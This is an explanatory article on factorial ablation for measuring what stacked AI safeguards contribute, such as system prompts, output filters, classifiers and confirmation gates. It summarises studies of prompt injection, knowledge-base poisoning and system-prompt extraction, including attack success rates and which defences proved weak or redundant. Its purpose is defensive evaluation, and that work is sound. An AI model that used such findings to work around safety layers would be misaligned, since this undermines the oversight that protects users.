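# Factorial ablation of safeguards in language model evaluations

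## Why a bundle of safeguards cannot be credited to its parts

Factorial ablation measures what each of several safeguards contributes to the safety of a system built on a language model. An ablation removes or disables part of a system to learn what that part contributes. A factorial design varies several parts together, so that each safeguard runs both with and without the others. The method matters for language models because developers often add several safeguards at once and publish only a single comparison with the unprotected system. Readers cannot tell from that comparison which safeguard produced the improvement.

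### What developers stack, and why

A safeguard is any measure that a developer adds to make a model's behaviour safer. One of the easiest to add is a system prompt, a block of general instructions that the model receives before anything a user types. Anthropic has used system prompts to tell its Claude models how to handle sensitive data and how to respond when someone requests a sensitive action. A system prompt works only to the extent that the model follows it. A mitigation module runs outside the model and inspects, blocks or changes its inputs, outputs or actions. Examples include a few lines of code that withhold any reply containing a password, and a classifier that sorts incoming requests into suspect and harmless. Safety training is also a safeguard, as is a confirmation step in which a person approves a risky action before the system takes it.

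Evaluators commonly score the outcome as an attack success rate, the share of harmful or adversarial test cases in which the system does what it should not. Studies define success differently. *Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge Bases* (He, 2026) planted false material in a question-answering system for UK building standards. An attack counted as successful only when the answer omitted the correct value, contained the attacker's value and was not a refusal. The refusal condition mattered because every version of the system that checked generated answers against their sources met the safety threshold by refusing 69 to 80 per cent of the poisoned questions. Accuracy on a clean database also fell by as much as 74 points. Evaluators therefore need to report over-refusal, meaning how often the system refuses or blocks a harmless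 request, alongside the attack success rate.

Much of the work on stacked safeguards concerns prompt injection, in which an attacker writes text that a model will follow as a legitimate instruction. The text may be in a web page, a document or the user's own message. *A Layered Security Framework Against Prompt Injection in RAG-Based Chatbots* (2026) gives the usual reasoning for stacking. One layer screens the user's input, another limits which instructions the model may follow based on their source, and a last layer checks the output for signs that the attacker has reached the goal, however the attack got in. The paper describes these layers as not redundant because each works at a different stage. But their effects overlap, since the output check would have blocked some of the attacks that the input screen blocks first. This overlap is good for security, but it makes it hard to determine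 how much credit each layer deserves.

In August 2025, for example, Anthropic described the protections in its browser extension for Claude. The company had improved its system prompts, blocked certain high-risk categories of website, and begun to build and test classifiers for suspicious instructions. It reported that safety mitigations had cut the attack success rate in autonomous mode, where the extension acts without asking, from 23.6 to 11.2 per cent. The software developer and blogger Willison (2025) noted that the test set held 123 cases, and called 11.2 per cent a catastrophic failure rate. Readers cannot tell from the two rates whether the fall came from the improved prompts, the blocked sites, or a combination.

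Anthropic's later figures have the same form. In a test of browser use, Anthropic found that attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 8.0 per cent of the time with no added safeguards, 7.6 per cent with the old safeguards and 1.4 per cent with improved ones. An Anthropic help page gives a single figure, below 0.08 per cent, for the entire configuration around Claude Opus 4.8.

Comparisons of this kind are enough for someone deciding whether to use the product, but not for a developer who wants to drop a part or reuse it elsewhere. *Deletion Is Not Substitution* (Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş, 2026) points out that every stage of a layered defence adds delay, memory use or another call to a model. Nobody wants that overhead from a stage that does nothing.

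### One difference, three unknowns

The smallest bundle, a safety system prompt and one mitigation module, gives four possible systems, or cells: neither safeguard, the prompt only, the module only, and both. A bundled comparison runs only the first and the last. For example, the attack success rate might be 40 per cent with neither safeguard and 10 per cent with both.

Write *P* for the change that the prompt makes when the module is off, and *M* for the change that the module makes when the prompt is off. There is a third quantity, the interaction *I*, which is the module's effect with the prompt on minus its effect with the prompt off. To get from neither to both, switch on the prompt, which changes the rate by *P*, and then the module, which changes it by *M* + *I* because the prompt is already there. Hence

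rate(both) − rate(neither) = *P* + *M* + *I*.

The bundled comparison supplies the left-hand side, −30 percentage points. The right-hand side has three unknowns, which a single equation cannot determine. Ten thousand runs of each system would estimate the −30 very precisely but would not help separate the three unknowns.

Four quite different sets of results could produce the same fall in attack success rate, from 40% to 10%. The first four numeric columns show attack success rates in per cent, and the last three show changes in percentage points.

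| Pattern | None | Prompt only | Module only | Both | *P* | *M* | *I* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the prompt matters | 40 | 10 | 40 | 10 | −30 | 0 | 0 |
| Only the module matters | 40 | 40 | 10 | 10 | 0 | −30 | 0 |
| Both are necessary | 40 | 40 | 40 | 10 | 0 | 0 | −30 |
| Either is enough | 40 | 10 | 10 | 10 | −30 | −30 | +30 |

If only the prompt matters, the developer can delete the module and lose nothing. If only the module matters, the prompt can go.

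It is easy to construct a case in which two safeguards are both necessary. Suppose a prompt tells the model to attach a warning label to any reply it rates as doubtful, and a module withholds labelled replies. Neither safeguard would withhold any replies alone, because the prompt only adds labels and the module only acts on replies that have them.

"Either is enough" is the expected result when safeguards overlap. The prompt leads the model to refuse a set of requests, and a filter blocks the replies to the same set. The interaction is positive because the two safeguards together lower the rate by less than the sum of their separate effects. Two falls of 30 points would take the rate from 40 to −20, but the rate cannot go below zero, so the interaction had to be at least +20. This will nearly always happen when strong safeguards are tested against a modest baseline. A developer in this position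 can remove one safeguard, whichever costs more, but not both.

Sohail and Haider (2026), in *Bounded Autonomy for Enterprise AI*, make claims about individual safeguards after testing them only as a bundle. They tested an assistant that carries out actions in a company's client-management software. Their system hides actions that the user has no permission for, validates the details of each proposed action, and holds sensitive workflows until a person confirms them. They ran the same 25 scenarios with all three layers on and with all three off. With the layers on, the assistant completed 23 tasks and did nothing unsafe; with them off, it completed 17 and made two unsafe changes, both to the wrong client's record. Sohail and Haider describe this as isolating the contribution of their mechanisms. They also count as confirmed a hypothesis that disabling each layer increases the failure it targets.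 But they never disabled one layer at a time, and they list those runs as future work. They write that only the disambiguation step or the confirmation gate could have stopped the two unsafe changes. Since both were off together, the experiment doesn't establish which would have stopped them, or whether either would have been sufficient.

They logged which layer stopped each bad action, but such a log credits whichever layer acts first and does not show what would have happened without that layer. With everything on, the permission filter stopped three unauthorised actions. With the filter off, the application's own authorisation check, which ran in both conditions, stopped three such actions instead, and none got through.

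### Adding one, removing one, adding in sequence

Developers who want to separate the effects of their safeguards usually use one of three methods. They add each safeguard by itself to an unprotected system, remove each one from the full system, or add the safeguards one after another and record the improvement at every step. All three methods measure simple effects. A simple effect is the change from switching on one safeguard while the others stay at a stated setting. The methods differ in that setting, and the four patterns show how much it affects the results. The figures below are the percentage points of improvement credited to the prompt and to the module, in that order, under each method.

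| Pattern | Add one to an empty system | Remove one from the full system | Add the prompt, then the module | Add the module, then the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the prompt matters | 30, 0 | 30, 0 | 30, 0 | 30, 0 |
| Only the module matters | 0, 30 | 0, 30 | 0, 30 | 0, 30 |
| Both are necessary | 0, 0 | 30, 30 | 0, 30 | 30, 0 |
| Either is enough | 30, 30 | 0, 0 | 30, 0 | 0, 30 |

Where there is no interaction, every remedy gives the right answer. Where there is one, they contradict each other.

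Adding one safeguard at a time measures each one's effect with all the others off. If either of two safeguards is enough to produce the full 30-point improvement, each is credited with 30 points, for a total of 60. If both are necessary, neither is credited with any improvement, even though together they produce all of it.

Removing one safeguard measures its effect with all the others on, and this errs in the opposite direction by giving redundant safeguards no credit. When two safeguards are redundant, each scores zero because the other would have stopped whatever it stops. The zero correctly measures what the system loses when only that safeguard is removed, but it does not mean the safeguard is idle. A developer who sees both zeros and deletes both safeguards is back at 40 per cent.

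When safeguards are added in sequence, each is measured with the earlier ones on and the later ones off, so changing the order can shift all the credit from one safeguard to another. The table still looks complete because, unlike with the other methods, the steps always sum to the total effect. If the prompt is added before the module, the results are the same whether only the prompt works or either safeguard is enough on its own, so a reader can't tell from the table whether the module is useless or would work without the prompt.

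The dependence on setting also appears in experimental results. He ran all eight combinations of three defence layers in the building-standards system. The layers interacted so strongly that even this full set of results could not isolate the contribution of any one layer.

### A cumulative table: guards for a research agent

*Deep Research with Open-Domain Evaluation and Multi-Stage Guardrails for Safety* (Huang, Zou and colleagues, 2025) contains a typical cumulative table. The paper tests a "deep research" agent, a system that takes a question, draws up a plan, searches the web and writes a report, with a guard at each of those stages. Three of the guards classify the material and grade its severity from 1 to 3. At the highest grade, the guard stops the process, though the planning guard may request a new plan instead. At the lower grades, the guards rewrite the material and pass it on.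 The guard at the research stage scores the sources and flags malicious ones. The test set had 828 queries, some harmful and some harmless but similar in wording.

With OpenAI's o4-mini as the underlying model, the defence success rate (here higher is better) and the over-refusal rate moved as follows.

| Guards on | Defence success, % | Gain, points | Over-refusal, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.41 | | 13.73 |
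| Input | 45.06 | 12.65 | 6.39 |
| Input, plan | 48.43 | 3.37 | 6.51 |
| Input, plan, research | 50.12 | 1.69 | 6.75 |
| Input, plan, research, output | 53.73 | 3.61 | 6.51 |

Huang and colleagues conclude that guarding the input contributes the largest marginal gain and that most of the safety improvement comes at that stage. This is true for the order they used, in which the input guard was added first. But its 12.65 points were measured with no other safeguards in place, while the output guard's 3.61 points were measured with all the others on, so the two figures are not directly comparable.

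The input and output guards may overlap in what they catch, because they work from the same taxonomy of harms. A harmful query that the input guard stops never becomes a report, so the output guard cannot block it. If the experiment had added the output guard first, that guard might have received much of the credit that now goes to the input guard. It might not have, though, because its error rates in the same paper are poor. With o4-mini as the underlying model, it missed 61 per cent of what it should have caught. The experiment ran 5 of the 16 possible combinations, adding the safeguards in one of 24 possible orders, and those five results do not determine what the output guard would do alone.

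The order of the cumulative table can be defended, since the guards act in that sequence whenever the agent runs. The table suits a team that is building the pipeline from the front and deciding whether to install the next guard. For that team, the output guard would bring an improvement of 3.61 points. The table is less useful to a team that can install only one guard, or that wants to know whether it could remove the input guard once the output guard is in place.

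The same problem arises in Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome is generally available*, which reports attack success rates on a newer and harder evaluation. For Claude Opus 4.5, the rate was 17.6 per cent before additional safeguards and 16.7 per cent with the strongest safeguards of November 2025, which used probes (detectors that read a model's internal activations). For Claude Opus 5, it was 3.8 per cent before safeguards and 0 per cent with probes and a safety classifier together. These figures don't separate the effect of the probes from that of the classifier, because the small drop with probes was measured on an older model and the page gives no figure for the classifier alone. The Opus 5 results are consistent with any of the four patterns.

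### Adding and removing the same filter

Few studies test a safeguard both by adding it to a system that has none and by removing it from a system that has the full set. In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models*, Deep, Emmons and colleagues (2026) did both for an output filter and got very different results.

In one experiment, an automated, adaptive attacker tried to extract three secrets from the system prompt of Gemini 2.5 Pro, with the model's built-in safety filters off. The experiment used six defences: security rules in the prompt, input screening, markers that set off user text as data, a ranking of instructions by priority, security rules repeated at both ends of the prompt, and an output filter that blocks any reply containing pieces of the system prompt. It tested nine configurations: no defence, each defence alone, all six together, and all six minus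 the output filter. Six defences allow 64 combinations, so 55 went untested.

In campaigns of up to 500 rounds of ten attempts each, neither the output filter alone nor the full stack let anything through. Each of the other five defences, running alone, allowed a leak within 300 rounds that scored at least 0.9 on a severity scale from 0 to 1. When Deep and colleagues removed the output filter from the full stack, 23 of 5,000 attempts produced a leak, and the worst scored 0.10.

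Adding the filter to an undefended system takes it from complete disclosure to none, but removing the filter from the full stack changes the leak rate by only 0.46 percentage points. Both figures are correct, because the other five defences were covering most of what the filter would have caught. A reader who saw only the removal figure would mistake the strongest safeguard in the study for a minor refinement.

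Without the filter, the five weaker defences together held the worst leak score to 0.10, although each had failed badly alone. Every secret found in a reply adds 0.30 to the score, so a maximum of 0.10 means that the scorer found no secrets in any of the 23 leaks. Deep and colleagues accordingly describe the layers as limiting severity. Adding the five to the filter doesn't show this benefit, because the leak rate with the filter was already zero. It is also unknown which of the five, or which pair, limited severity, because Deep and colleagues never removed any of them individually.

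There are other reasons for some caution about the study. Six of its seven authors work for Swept AI, which sells security testing for AI systems, and their abstract recommends tools like the company's own. The filter and the scorer both rely on matching strings of text. The authors acknowledge that a reply that gave a secret away in other words would pass the filter and also score zero, so the perfect record partly reflects the choice of scorer. They also report a total of 15,000 attacks for six confirmatory runs of 5,000 each, which should come to 30,000. These problems don't affect the contrast between adding and removing the filter, because the same scorer was used throughout.

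### Removal across different models

A removal study can also wrongly suggest that a component is equally important in every system. In *SafeRedirect*, Pan, Wu and Yao (2026) removed parts of a single safety prompt and tested the effect on three models. The prompt addresses cases where a model produces harmful text because an otherwise legitimate technical task seems to require it. It opens with a detailed description of when it applies and then gives three instructions: let the task fail, output a fixed refusal, and leave the placeholders in the task's data unfilled. The logic of removing parts of one safeguard is the same as that of removing separate safeguards.

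The table gives the share of unsafe responses in per cent, averaged over three kinds of task.

| Version of the prompt | Grok 4.1 Fast | MiniMax M2.7 | Kimi K2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 90.7 | 69.3 | 82.3 |
| Full prompt | 4.0 | 26.7 | 3.0 |
| Without permission to fail | 49.3 | 40.3 | 19.3 |
| Without the fixed refusal | 81.7 | 40.3 | 2.7 |
| Without the placeholder rule | 3.0 | 50.3 | 23.3 |

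On Grok, removing the fixed refusal eliminates nearly all of the protection, while removing the placeholder rule makes almost no difference. On Kimi, the effects are reversed. On MiniMax, removing either safeguard weakens the protection. A developer who tested the removals only on Grok would have dropped the placeholder rule as unnecessary and, on moving to Kimi, seen unsafe responses rise from 3 to 23 per cent.

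The undefended rates allow a further check that Pan and colleagues do not make. If the parts worked independently, the losses from removing them one at a time should add up to roughly the total fall from the undefended rate. On Grok the three losses sum to 122 points, against a total fall of 86.7. The parts must therefore depend on one another, as in the pattern where both are necessary, and adding the losses counts the same improvement more than once. On Kimi the three losses sum to only 36.3 points, against a fall of 79.3. The opening description, which stayed in place during those removals, could explain some of the gap. But when Pan and colleagues made it vaguer, Kimi lost 12.3 points, which raises the sum to only 48.6. Most likely the parts overlap on Kimi, so that when one is missing the others make up for much of it. MiniMax comes nearest to simple addition, with losses of 50.8 points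 against a fall of 42.6.

The sum can show that instructions interact, but not which ones. Finding out which instructions depend on each other on Grok would require running the versions with two of them missing.

### How common the remedies are

Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş looked at how 19 papers on layered defences against prompt injection measured each layer's contribution. Sixteen papers removed or isolated components. The other three compared whole systems or did not measure contributions.

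By the methods listed, three of the 16 papers removed components from the full system. Four added layers cumulatively or compared nested configurations, and one of those also ran each detection engine by itself. Four tested each part alone and then the combination, and another four tested parts mostly or entirely in isolation. Only one, on a layered framework for retrieval-based chatbots, ran all subsets of its layers. The sample came from keyword and database searches, not a systematic review, and a language model helped code the papers, so the rarity of full crossing deserves more weight than the exact split. The paper that compiled the sample also reports experiments on a gateway called BARBICAN, which add the complication that "removing" a layer can mean several different things.

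The count may slightly understate the usable evidence. One entry in the sample combines a firewall on an agent's tool inputs with another on its tool outputs, and its developers tested each alone and both together. For a two-part defence, those three runs and an undefended baseline fill all four cells of the factorial design, so readers can calculate the interaction even if the paper doesn't report it.

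## How a 2×2 design separates two safeguards

Separating the effects of two safeguards takes four rates and some subtraction. Each safeguard is a factor, meaning something the experimenter varies, with two levels, off and on. Two factors with two levels each make a 2×2 design, which has four cells, one for each combination of levels. Suppose an evaluator runs all four cells and finds an attack success rate of 40 per cent with neither safeguard, 20 per cent with only the system prompt, 10 per cent with only the module and 5 per cent with both.

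The usual labels for the cells come from Frank Yates's *Complex Experiments* (1935), where (1) marks an agricultural plot with no treatment and each lower-case letter marks a treatment the plot received. The table below uses *a* for the prompt and *b* for the module, with values in per cent and percentage points.

| | Module off | Module on | Effect of the module |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt off | (1) = 40 | *b* = 10 | −30 |
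| Prompt on | *a* = 20 | *ab* = 5 | −15 |
| Effect of the prompt | −20 | −5 | |

### Simple effects, main effects and the interaction

The margins of the table hold the four simple effects:

- prompt, with the module off: *a* − (1) = 20 − 40 = −20
- prompt, with the module on: *ab* − *b* = 5 − 10 = −5
- module, with the prompt off: *b* − (1) = 10 − 40 = −30
- module, with the prompt on: *ab* − *a* = 5 − 20 = −15

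A safeguard's main effect is the average of its simple effects. This is (−20 − 5)/2 = −12.5 points for the prompt and (−30 − 15)/2 = −22.5 points for the module.

The difference between the module's simple effects gives an interaction of −15 − (−30) = +15. The prompt's simple effects give the same value, −5 − (−20) = +15, because both calculations reduce to *ab* − *a* − *b* + (1). The interaction is therefore a property of the two safeguards together, not of either one alone.

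These figures solve the equation that a bundled comparison leaves open. *P* is −20, *M* is −30 and *I* is +15, which add up to the bundle's −35. The two main effects also add up to −35:

½[(*ab* − *b*) + (*a* − (1))] + ½[(*ab* − *a*) + (*b* − (1))] = *ab* − (1).

Each main effect includes half of the interaction. The prompt's −12.5 is −20 + 7.5, and the module's −22.5 is −30 + 7.5. Averaging the credit each safeguard would get under the two possible orders of adding them gives the same result. The equal split is a convention and does not follow from the four rates.

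A developer cannot determine from main effects alone whether it is safe to remove a safeguard. Each safeguard's main effect is −15 whether the fall from 40 to 10 per cent requires both safeguards or either one is enough. Only the interaction differs, at −30 when both are necessary and +30 when either is enough.

Yates defined the interaction as half the difference between the simple effects, which would make it +7.5 here. He halved it so that it would have the same precision as the main effects, and so that the simple effects could be found by subtracting it from or adding it to the main effect, which gives −12.5 − 7.5 = −20 with the module off and −12.5 + 7.5 = −5 with it on. From here on, *interaction* means the whole difference, +15, so anyone comparing it with a published figure needs to check which definition the paper used.

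Yates added the factor of one half to the definition of an interaction only after he had read his paper to the Royal Statistical Society, where Jerzy Neyman objected that such experiments estimate interactions with low precision. According to VSNi's *The rule of three*, a history of Rothamsted's statisticians, the change reduced the standard error but was not quite a fair response to Neyman. Halving an estimate also halves its standard error, so an interaction is equally hard to detect under either definition.

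Yates also warned that the additive rule, which defines an interaction as a departure from simple addition, is the statistician's choice rather than a property of the data. On a ratio scale the example has no interaction, because the prompt halves the rate whether the module is on or off.

### Why vary both at once

Ronald Fisher, who developed the theory of field experiments at Rothamsted, thought it was a mistake to change one thing at a time, as many experimenters learn to do. In a passage from *The arrangement of field experiments* (1926) that Yates quotes, Fisher wrote that Nature responds best to "a logical and carefully thought out questionnaire" and will often refuse to answer a single question until the experimenter has raised another topic.

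A 2×2 design needs fewer runs than two separate experiments because every run counts toward both main effects. With 100 runs in each cell, or 400 in total, the prompt's main effect compares the 200 runs that had the prompt with the 200 that did not. The module's main effect compares the same 400 runs, divided by whether they had the module. Two separate experiments with 200 runs on each side would need 800. Yates described each plot (here, each run) as "used twice over". This advantage doesn't extend to simple effects, such as the prompt's effect when the module is absent. Each simple effect uses only half of the runs, so its standard error is about 1.4 times as large.

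Rothamsted had both kinds of experiment in its own fields. In the wheat trial on Broadbalk, under the scheme adopted in 1852, the effect of a given mineral salt mostly came down to the difference between a single pair of plots. In the barley trial on Hoosfield, laid out the same year, the minerals ran in strips along the field and the nitrogen treatments ran across them, so nearly the whole field entered into each comparison. Hoosfield also showed how each fertiliser worked with and without the others. (Its weakness was that the strips were not in random order, and a slope in soil fertility could pass for an effect of nitrogen.)

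Yates used a trial on peas to illustrate what one-at-a-time testing can miss. Over six plots, nitrogen raised the total yield by 47.8 pounds without potash but by only 19.6 with it. Potash lowered the yield by 9.8 pounds without nitrogen and by 38.0 with it. Yates imagined an experimenter who tested nitrogen only on plots with potash, and potash only on plots with nitrogen. The experimenter would rightly have rejected potash, but would also have dismissed nitrogen as trivial. The interaction was not statistically significant, and Yates did not claim that it was real. But a removal study of two safeguards has the same form as his imagined experiment, because it tests each safeguard only with the other present. In the worked example, such a study would measure the 5 points that the prompt adds to the other safeguard, but not the 20 that it provides alone.

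Fisher thought the most important reason for using factorial designs was that varying the other conditions gives a conclusion a wider basis. Yates illustrated this with a dispute between two researchers. One tests fertilisers on what he thinks is the best variety of a crop. After three years, the other announces that a different variety is much better and asks whether the fertiliser results still apply. The first replies that the variety trials all used a level of manuring he would no longer recommend. Neither has any evidence about the combination that farmers will now grow. The same problem arises when one team tunes a filter with last year's system prompt while another team rewrites the prompt. Testing both prompts with and without the filter would show whether the filter's results still apply under the new prompt.

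### Two answers for the price of one

Clinical researchers rarely used factorial trials until the 1980s, and many of those who did were not interested in interactions. *Factorial clinical trials in the presence and absence of plausible statistical interactions* (Walwyn, Kingkaew and colleagues, 2026) traces this approach to Richard Peto, who argued in 1978 that a 2×2 trial could provide "two independent answers for the price of one".

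The standard example is ISIS-2, a trial that randomised 17,187 patients with suspected heart attacks to the clot-dissolving drug streptokinase, aspirin, both or neither, with placebos in place of the missing drugs. The investigators wanted to know what each drug did without the other. Comparing patients who had only streptokinase with patients who had neither drug measures this directly for streptokinase, but it uses only half of the patients. If the drugs do not interact, streptokinase has the same effect with and without aspirin, so its main effect equals both simple effects and can be estimated from all the patients. The investigators reported that the effects on vascular deaths "appeared to be additive" but, as Walwyn and colleagues note, gave no details of the interaction.

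Researchers in the other school follow Fisher and Yates and run all the cells because an interaction is plausible. They typically study packages with several parts. In a British research programme called AFFINITIE, for example, each trial assigned about 130 NHS trusts to usual or enhanced reports on their use of blood transfusions, and to usual or enhanced support for staff. Because the researchers expected that the reports and the support might affect each other, they planned the sample size to allow for an interaction and set out to estimate it along with both main effects.

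The two schools have argued since 1935. Neyman held that experimenters want simple effects, that factorial experiments estimate these poorly, and that an interaction can be large enough to mislead but too small to detect. Yates replied that nobody had claimed main effects were the same as simple effects, and that only a factorial experiment can reveal an interaction. Both were right, and their arguments together favor running more cases in a factorial design over going back to testing one safeguard at a time.

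Some later statisticians proposed, as a compromise, testing for an interaction and assuming there is none if the test finds nothing. Walwyn and colleagues review work showing that this procedure can produce more false positives than its stated error rate allows and gives biased estimates even when no interaction exists. They attribute the problems in this literature to a mismatch between the effect researchers want to estimate and the comparison they calculate, not to the design itself.

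The assumption of no interaction is hard to defend for safeguards because a prompt and a filter often stop the same attacks, whereas two drugs may act through unrelated mechanisms. In the worked example, an analysis that assumed no interaction would put the prompt's effect at 12.5 points, although a system without the module would gain 20. It would also predict that 1.25 per cent of attacks get past both safeguards, when the true figure is 5 per cent.

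### Which number answers which decision

Developers can avoid most of these difficulties by writing down the decision first. Each decision compares particular cells, and those cells determine the quantity.

| Decision | Quantity | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Add the module to a system that has the prompt | *ab* − *a* | −15 |
| Add the prompt to an unprotected system | *a* − (1) | −20 |
| Drop the prompt and keep the module | *b* − *ab* | +5 |
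| Install the module instead of the prompt | *b* − *a* | −10 |
| Install both or neither | *ab* − (1) | −35 |
| Ship the prompt to customers, half of whom run the module | main effect of the prompt | −12.5 |
| Find out whether the safeguards overlap | interaction | +15 |

The first row is probably the most common case, since most products already have a system prompt when someone proposes a filter. In that case, the right figure for the filter's benefit is 15 points. Its main effect, 22.5 points, overstates that benefit by half because it averages in the 30-point gain for a system without the prompt.

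A safeguard's main effect is useful in practice only when the safeguard will go into a mixture of systems, half with the other safeguard and half without it. If nine in ten customers run the module, the prompt's average effect is 0.9 × (−5) + 0.1 × (−20) = −6.5 points, about half of its main effect. The clinical literature that Walwyn and colleagues review includes a target quantity of this form, the effect of one treatment when patients receive the other according to usual practice. A main effect has equal weights because the experimenter chose to give every cell the same number of runs, which usually has nothing to do with how customers configure the product.

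### From test cases to estimates

The evaluator runs the same attacks in all four cells, so a difference between cells cannot come from one cell getting harder attacks. With 100 attacks, this produces 400 rows of data. Each row records which attack was run, whether the prompt was on, whether the module was on, and whether the attack succeeded (1) or failed (0).

The four averages already give every effect in the example. A regression gives the same estimates along with their uncertainty, and it extends to more factors. For test case *i*, the model is

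*y* = α*ᵢ* + β·*prompt* + γ·*module* + δ·(*prompt* × *module*) + error.

The term α*ᵢ* gives each test case its own baseline, which accounts for some attacks being harder than others. The product term represents the interaction. The meaning of the other coefficients depends on how the analyst codes off and on, commonly as 0 and 1 (dummy coding) or −1 and +1 (effect coding). The coefficients for the worked example are as follows, in percentage points, with the intercept averaged over test cases.

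| Coefficient | 0/1, with product | 0/1, without product | −1/+1, with product | −1/+1, without product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intercept | 40 | 36.25 | 18.75 | 18.75 |
| Prompt | −20 | −12.5 | −6.25 | −6.25 |
| Module | −30 | −22.5 | −11.25 | −11.25 |
| Product | +15 | | +3.75 | |

Under 0/1 coding with the product term, the coefficient on the prompt is a simple effect, the change when the module is at 0. Analysts often misread it as the main effect. If they drop the product term, it becomes the main effect and changes from −20 to −12.5 on the same data. Under −1/+1 coding, the coefficients on the prompt and the module are the same with or without the product term. But going from −1 to +1 spans two units, so each coefficient is half the corresponding main effect, and the product's coefficient is a quarter of the interaction. Coding the levels as −½ and +½ gives the main effects of the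 prompt (−12.5) and the module (−22.5) and their interaction (+15) directly.

Walwyn and colleagues reanalyse a smoking trial that shows how much this can matter. The trial tested two kinds of text message on 1,310 smokers. At one month, 41 per cent of those who received neither kind had stopped smoking, compared with 43 per cent of those who received either kind alone and 31 per cent of those who received both. In a logistic regression with 0/1 coding, the coefficient on the first kind of message was −0.19 without the product term and +0.07 with it. The −0.19 is an average over people who did and did not get the other messages, while the +0.07 applies only to people who did not. A reader who didn't know about the coding might think the messages had gone from harmful to helpful. Neither coefficient was statistically significant, but the interaction was. With −1/+1 coding, the coefficient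 was −0.10 in both models.

Finally, analysts cluster the standard errors by test case, which treats all the rows from one attack as a single unit. The 400 rows are not independent, because each attack appears four times and an attack that succeeds in one cell is more likely to succeed in another. Clustering also accounts for replicates, which are repeated runs of a test case in the same cell. Running each attack ten times in every cell would produce 4,000 rows, but still from only 100 attacks.

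### A worked template: Legal RAG Bench

*Legal RAG Bench* (Butler and Butler, 2026) applies this analysis to language models, although its factors are models and not safeguards. The system under test answers questions about criminal law in the Australian state of Victoria. An embedding model, which matches texts by meaning, finds relevant passages in a collection of 4,876, and a language model writes an answer from them. Butler and Butler tested all six combinations of three embedding models and two language models on the same 100 questions. They fitted the regression above, with a baseline for each question, product terms for the interaction and errors clustered by question.

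One outcome was groundedness, the percentage of answers that the retrieved passages support.

| Embedding model | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.2 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text Embedding 3 Large | 96 | 87 | −9 |
| Gemini Embedding 001 | 92 | 82 | −10 |
| Kanon 2 Embedder | 95 | 97 | +2 |

The main effect of switching to GPT-5.2 is −5.7 points, the average of the three changes. It is statistically significant but describes none of the three systems well. The interaction is also significant (*p* = 0.017), and Butler and Butler conclude that no single ranking of the language models fits this outcome. They reported the simple effects, which a reader choosing a language model for an existing retrieval system would want. They also calculated the main effect as an average. Using the language model's coefficient instead would have given −9, because their coding made Text Embedding 3 Large the baseline.

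For correctness, the switch changed the score by −1, −2 and −2 points, and the interaction was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.96). Butler and Butler describe the gains on this outcome as additive. The estimates support this description for these six systems, but a test on 100 questions could miss an interaction of several points.

One comparison in the paper is not worth copying. As evidence that the embedding model matters more than the language model, the paper notes that Kanon 2 Embedder scores 11.7 points higher on correctness than Gemini 3.1 Pro. These scores are averages over different sets of systems, and nobody can replace a language model with an embedding model. The meaningful comparison is between the effects of changing each component. Changing the embedding model moves average correctness by up to 20 points, while changing the language model moves it by less than 2. This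 supports the paper's conclusion, but only for the models tested, since including a much weaker language model would have made the choice of language model look more important. Similarly, a finding that filters matter more than prompts may only mean that the experimenter compared a good filter with a poor prompt.

Butler and Butler disclose that they founded the company that makes Kanon 2 Embedder. GPT-5.2 graded all the answers, including its own, and the 99 per cent accuracy they report for it as a judge comes from an internal review.

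### One term, two meanings

Papers that run every cell do not always mean the same thing by "main effect". Jadhav, La Placa and colleagues (2026) use the term in two ways in *Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation*. They varied a coding prompt's output format (none, JSON or XML), the persona the model should adopt, and the urgency of the request, with three levels of each. They ran all 27 combinations on 164 programming problems and measured the percentage that each of five OpenAI models solved at the first attempt.

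In the paper's formula for the interaction, a main effect is the change from adding one feature to a plain prompt, which is a simple effect. In its table of main effects, each figure is the feature's effect averaged over all settings of the other two features. For GPT-4o-mini, the two definitions give opposite signs for the effect of asking for JSON. Adding JSON to a plain prompt raised the score by 5.5 points, from 73.8 to 79.3 per cent. On average across the nine combinations of persona and urgency, it lowered the score by 2.7 points, from 78.1 to 75.4 per cent.

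Jadhav and colleagues also define "three-way interaction" differently from Yates. For Yates, it measures how much the interaction between two factors changes when the third is switched on. Jadhav and colleagues predict a score by adding the three separate changes to the plain prompt's score, then call the whole gap between the predicted and measured scores the three-way interaction. That gap also includes the interactions between each pair of features, so it can be large even when there is no interaction among all three.

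The largest gap was −12.2 points, for GPT-4o-mini with JSON, an expert persona and moderate urgency. The additive prediction was 85.4 per cent and the measured score was 73.2 per cent. Jadhav and colleagues equate this gap with about 20 additional failures in 164 problems. But the model scored 73.8 per cent with the plain prompt, so adding all three features led to about one more failure. The other 19 or so are predicted gains that did not occur. Jadhav and colleagues count all eight combinations of three features as degradation for this model. One of these, XML with an expert persona and extreme urgency, scored 84.8 per cent, which equalled the model's best score in any of the 27 conditions.

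## When the effect of one safeguard depends on another

In the worked example, the system prompt and the mitigation module had an interaction of +15 points, which measures how far their effects depart from simple addition. Several mechanisms can produce an interaction, and a developer cannot tell the cause from the number alone but would respond differently to each.

### How safeguards come to interact

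Suppose ten attacks, numbered 1 to 10, all succeed against an unprotected system. The table shows which attacks the system stops in each of the other cells. Each attack counts for 10 percentage points.

| Mechanism | Prompt only stops | Module only stops | Both together stop | Interaction, points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Redundancy | 1–6 | 1–6 | 1–6 | +60 |
| Complementarity | none | none | 1–6 | −60 |
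| Interference | 1–3 | 4–9 | 1–5 | +40 |
| Sequence | 1–6 | 4–9 | 1–9 (prompt 1–6, module 7–9) | +30 |

Two safeguards are redundant when they stop the same attacks, so a safeguard that does well alone may add nothing to a stack. Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, found a clear example among checks that approve or block an AI agent's actions before it takes them. One check was a layer of 174 text-matching rules, and the others were language models acting as "judges". Adding rules about cloud services cut the rule layer's miss rate from 13.9 to 11.1 per cent. But when the rule layer ran alongside any three of the four judges, the same dangerous actions got through with or without the added rules.

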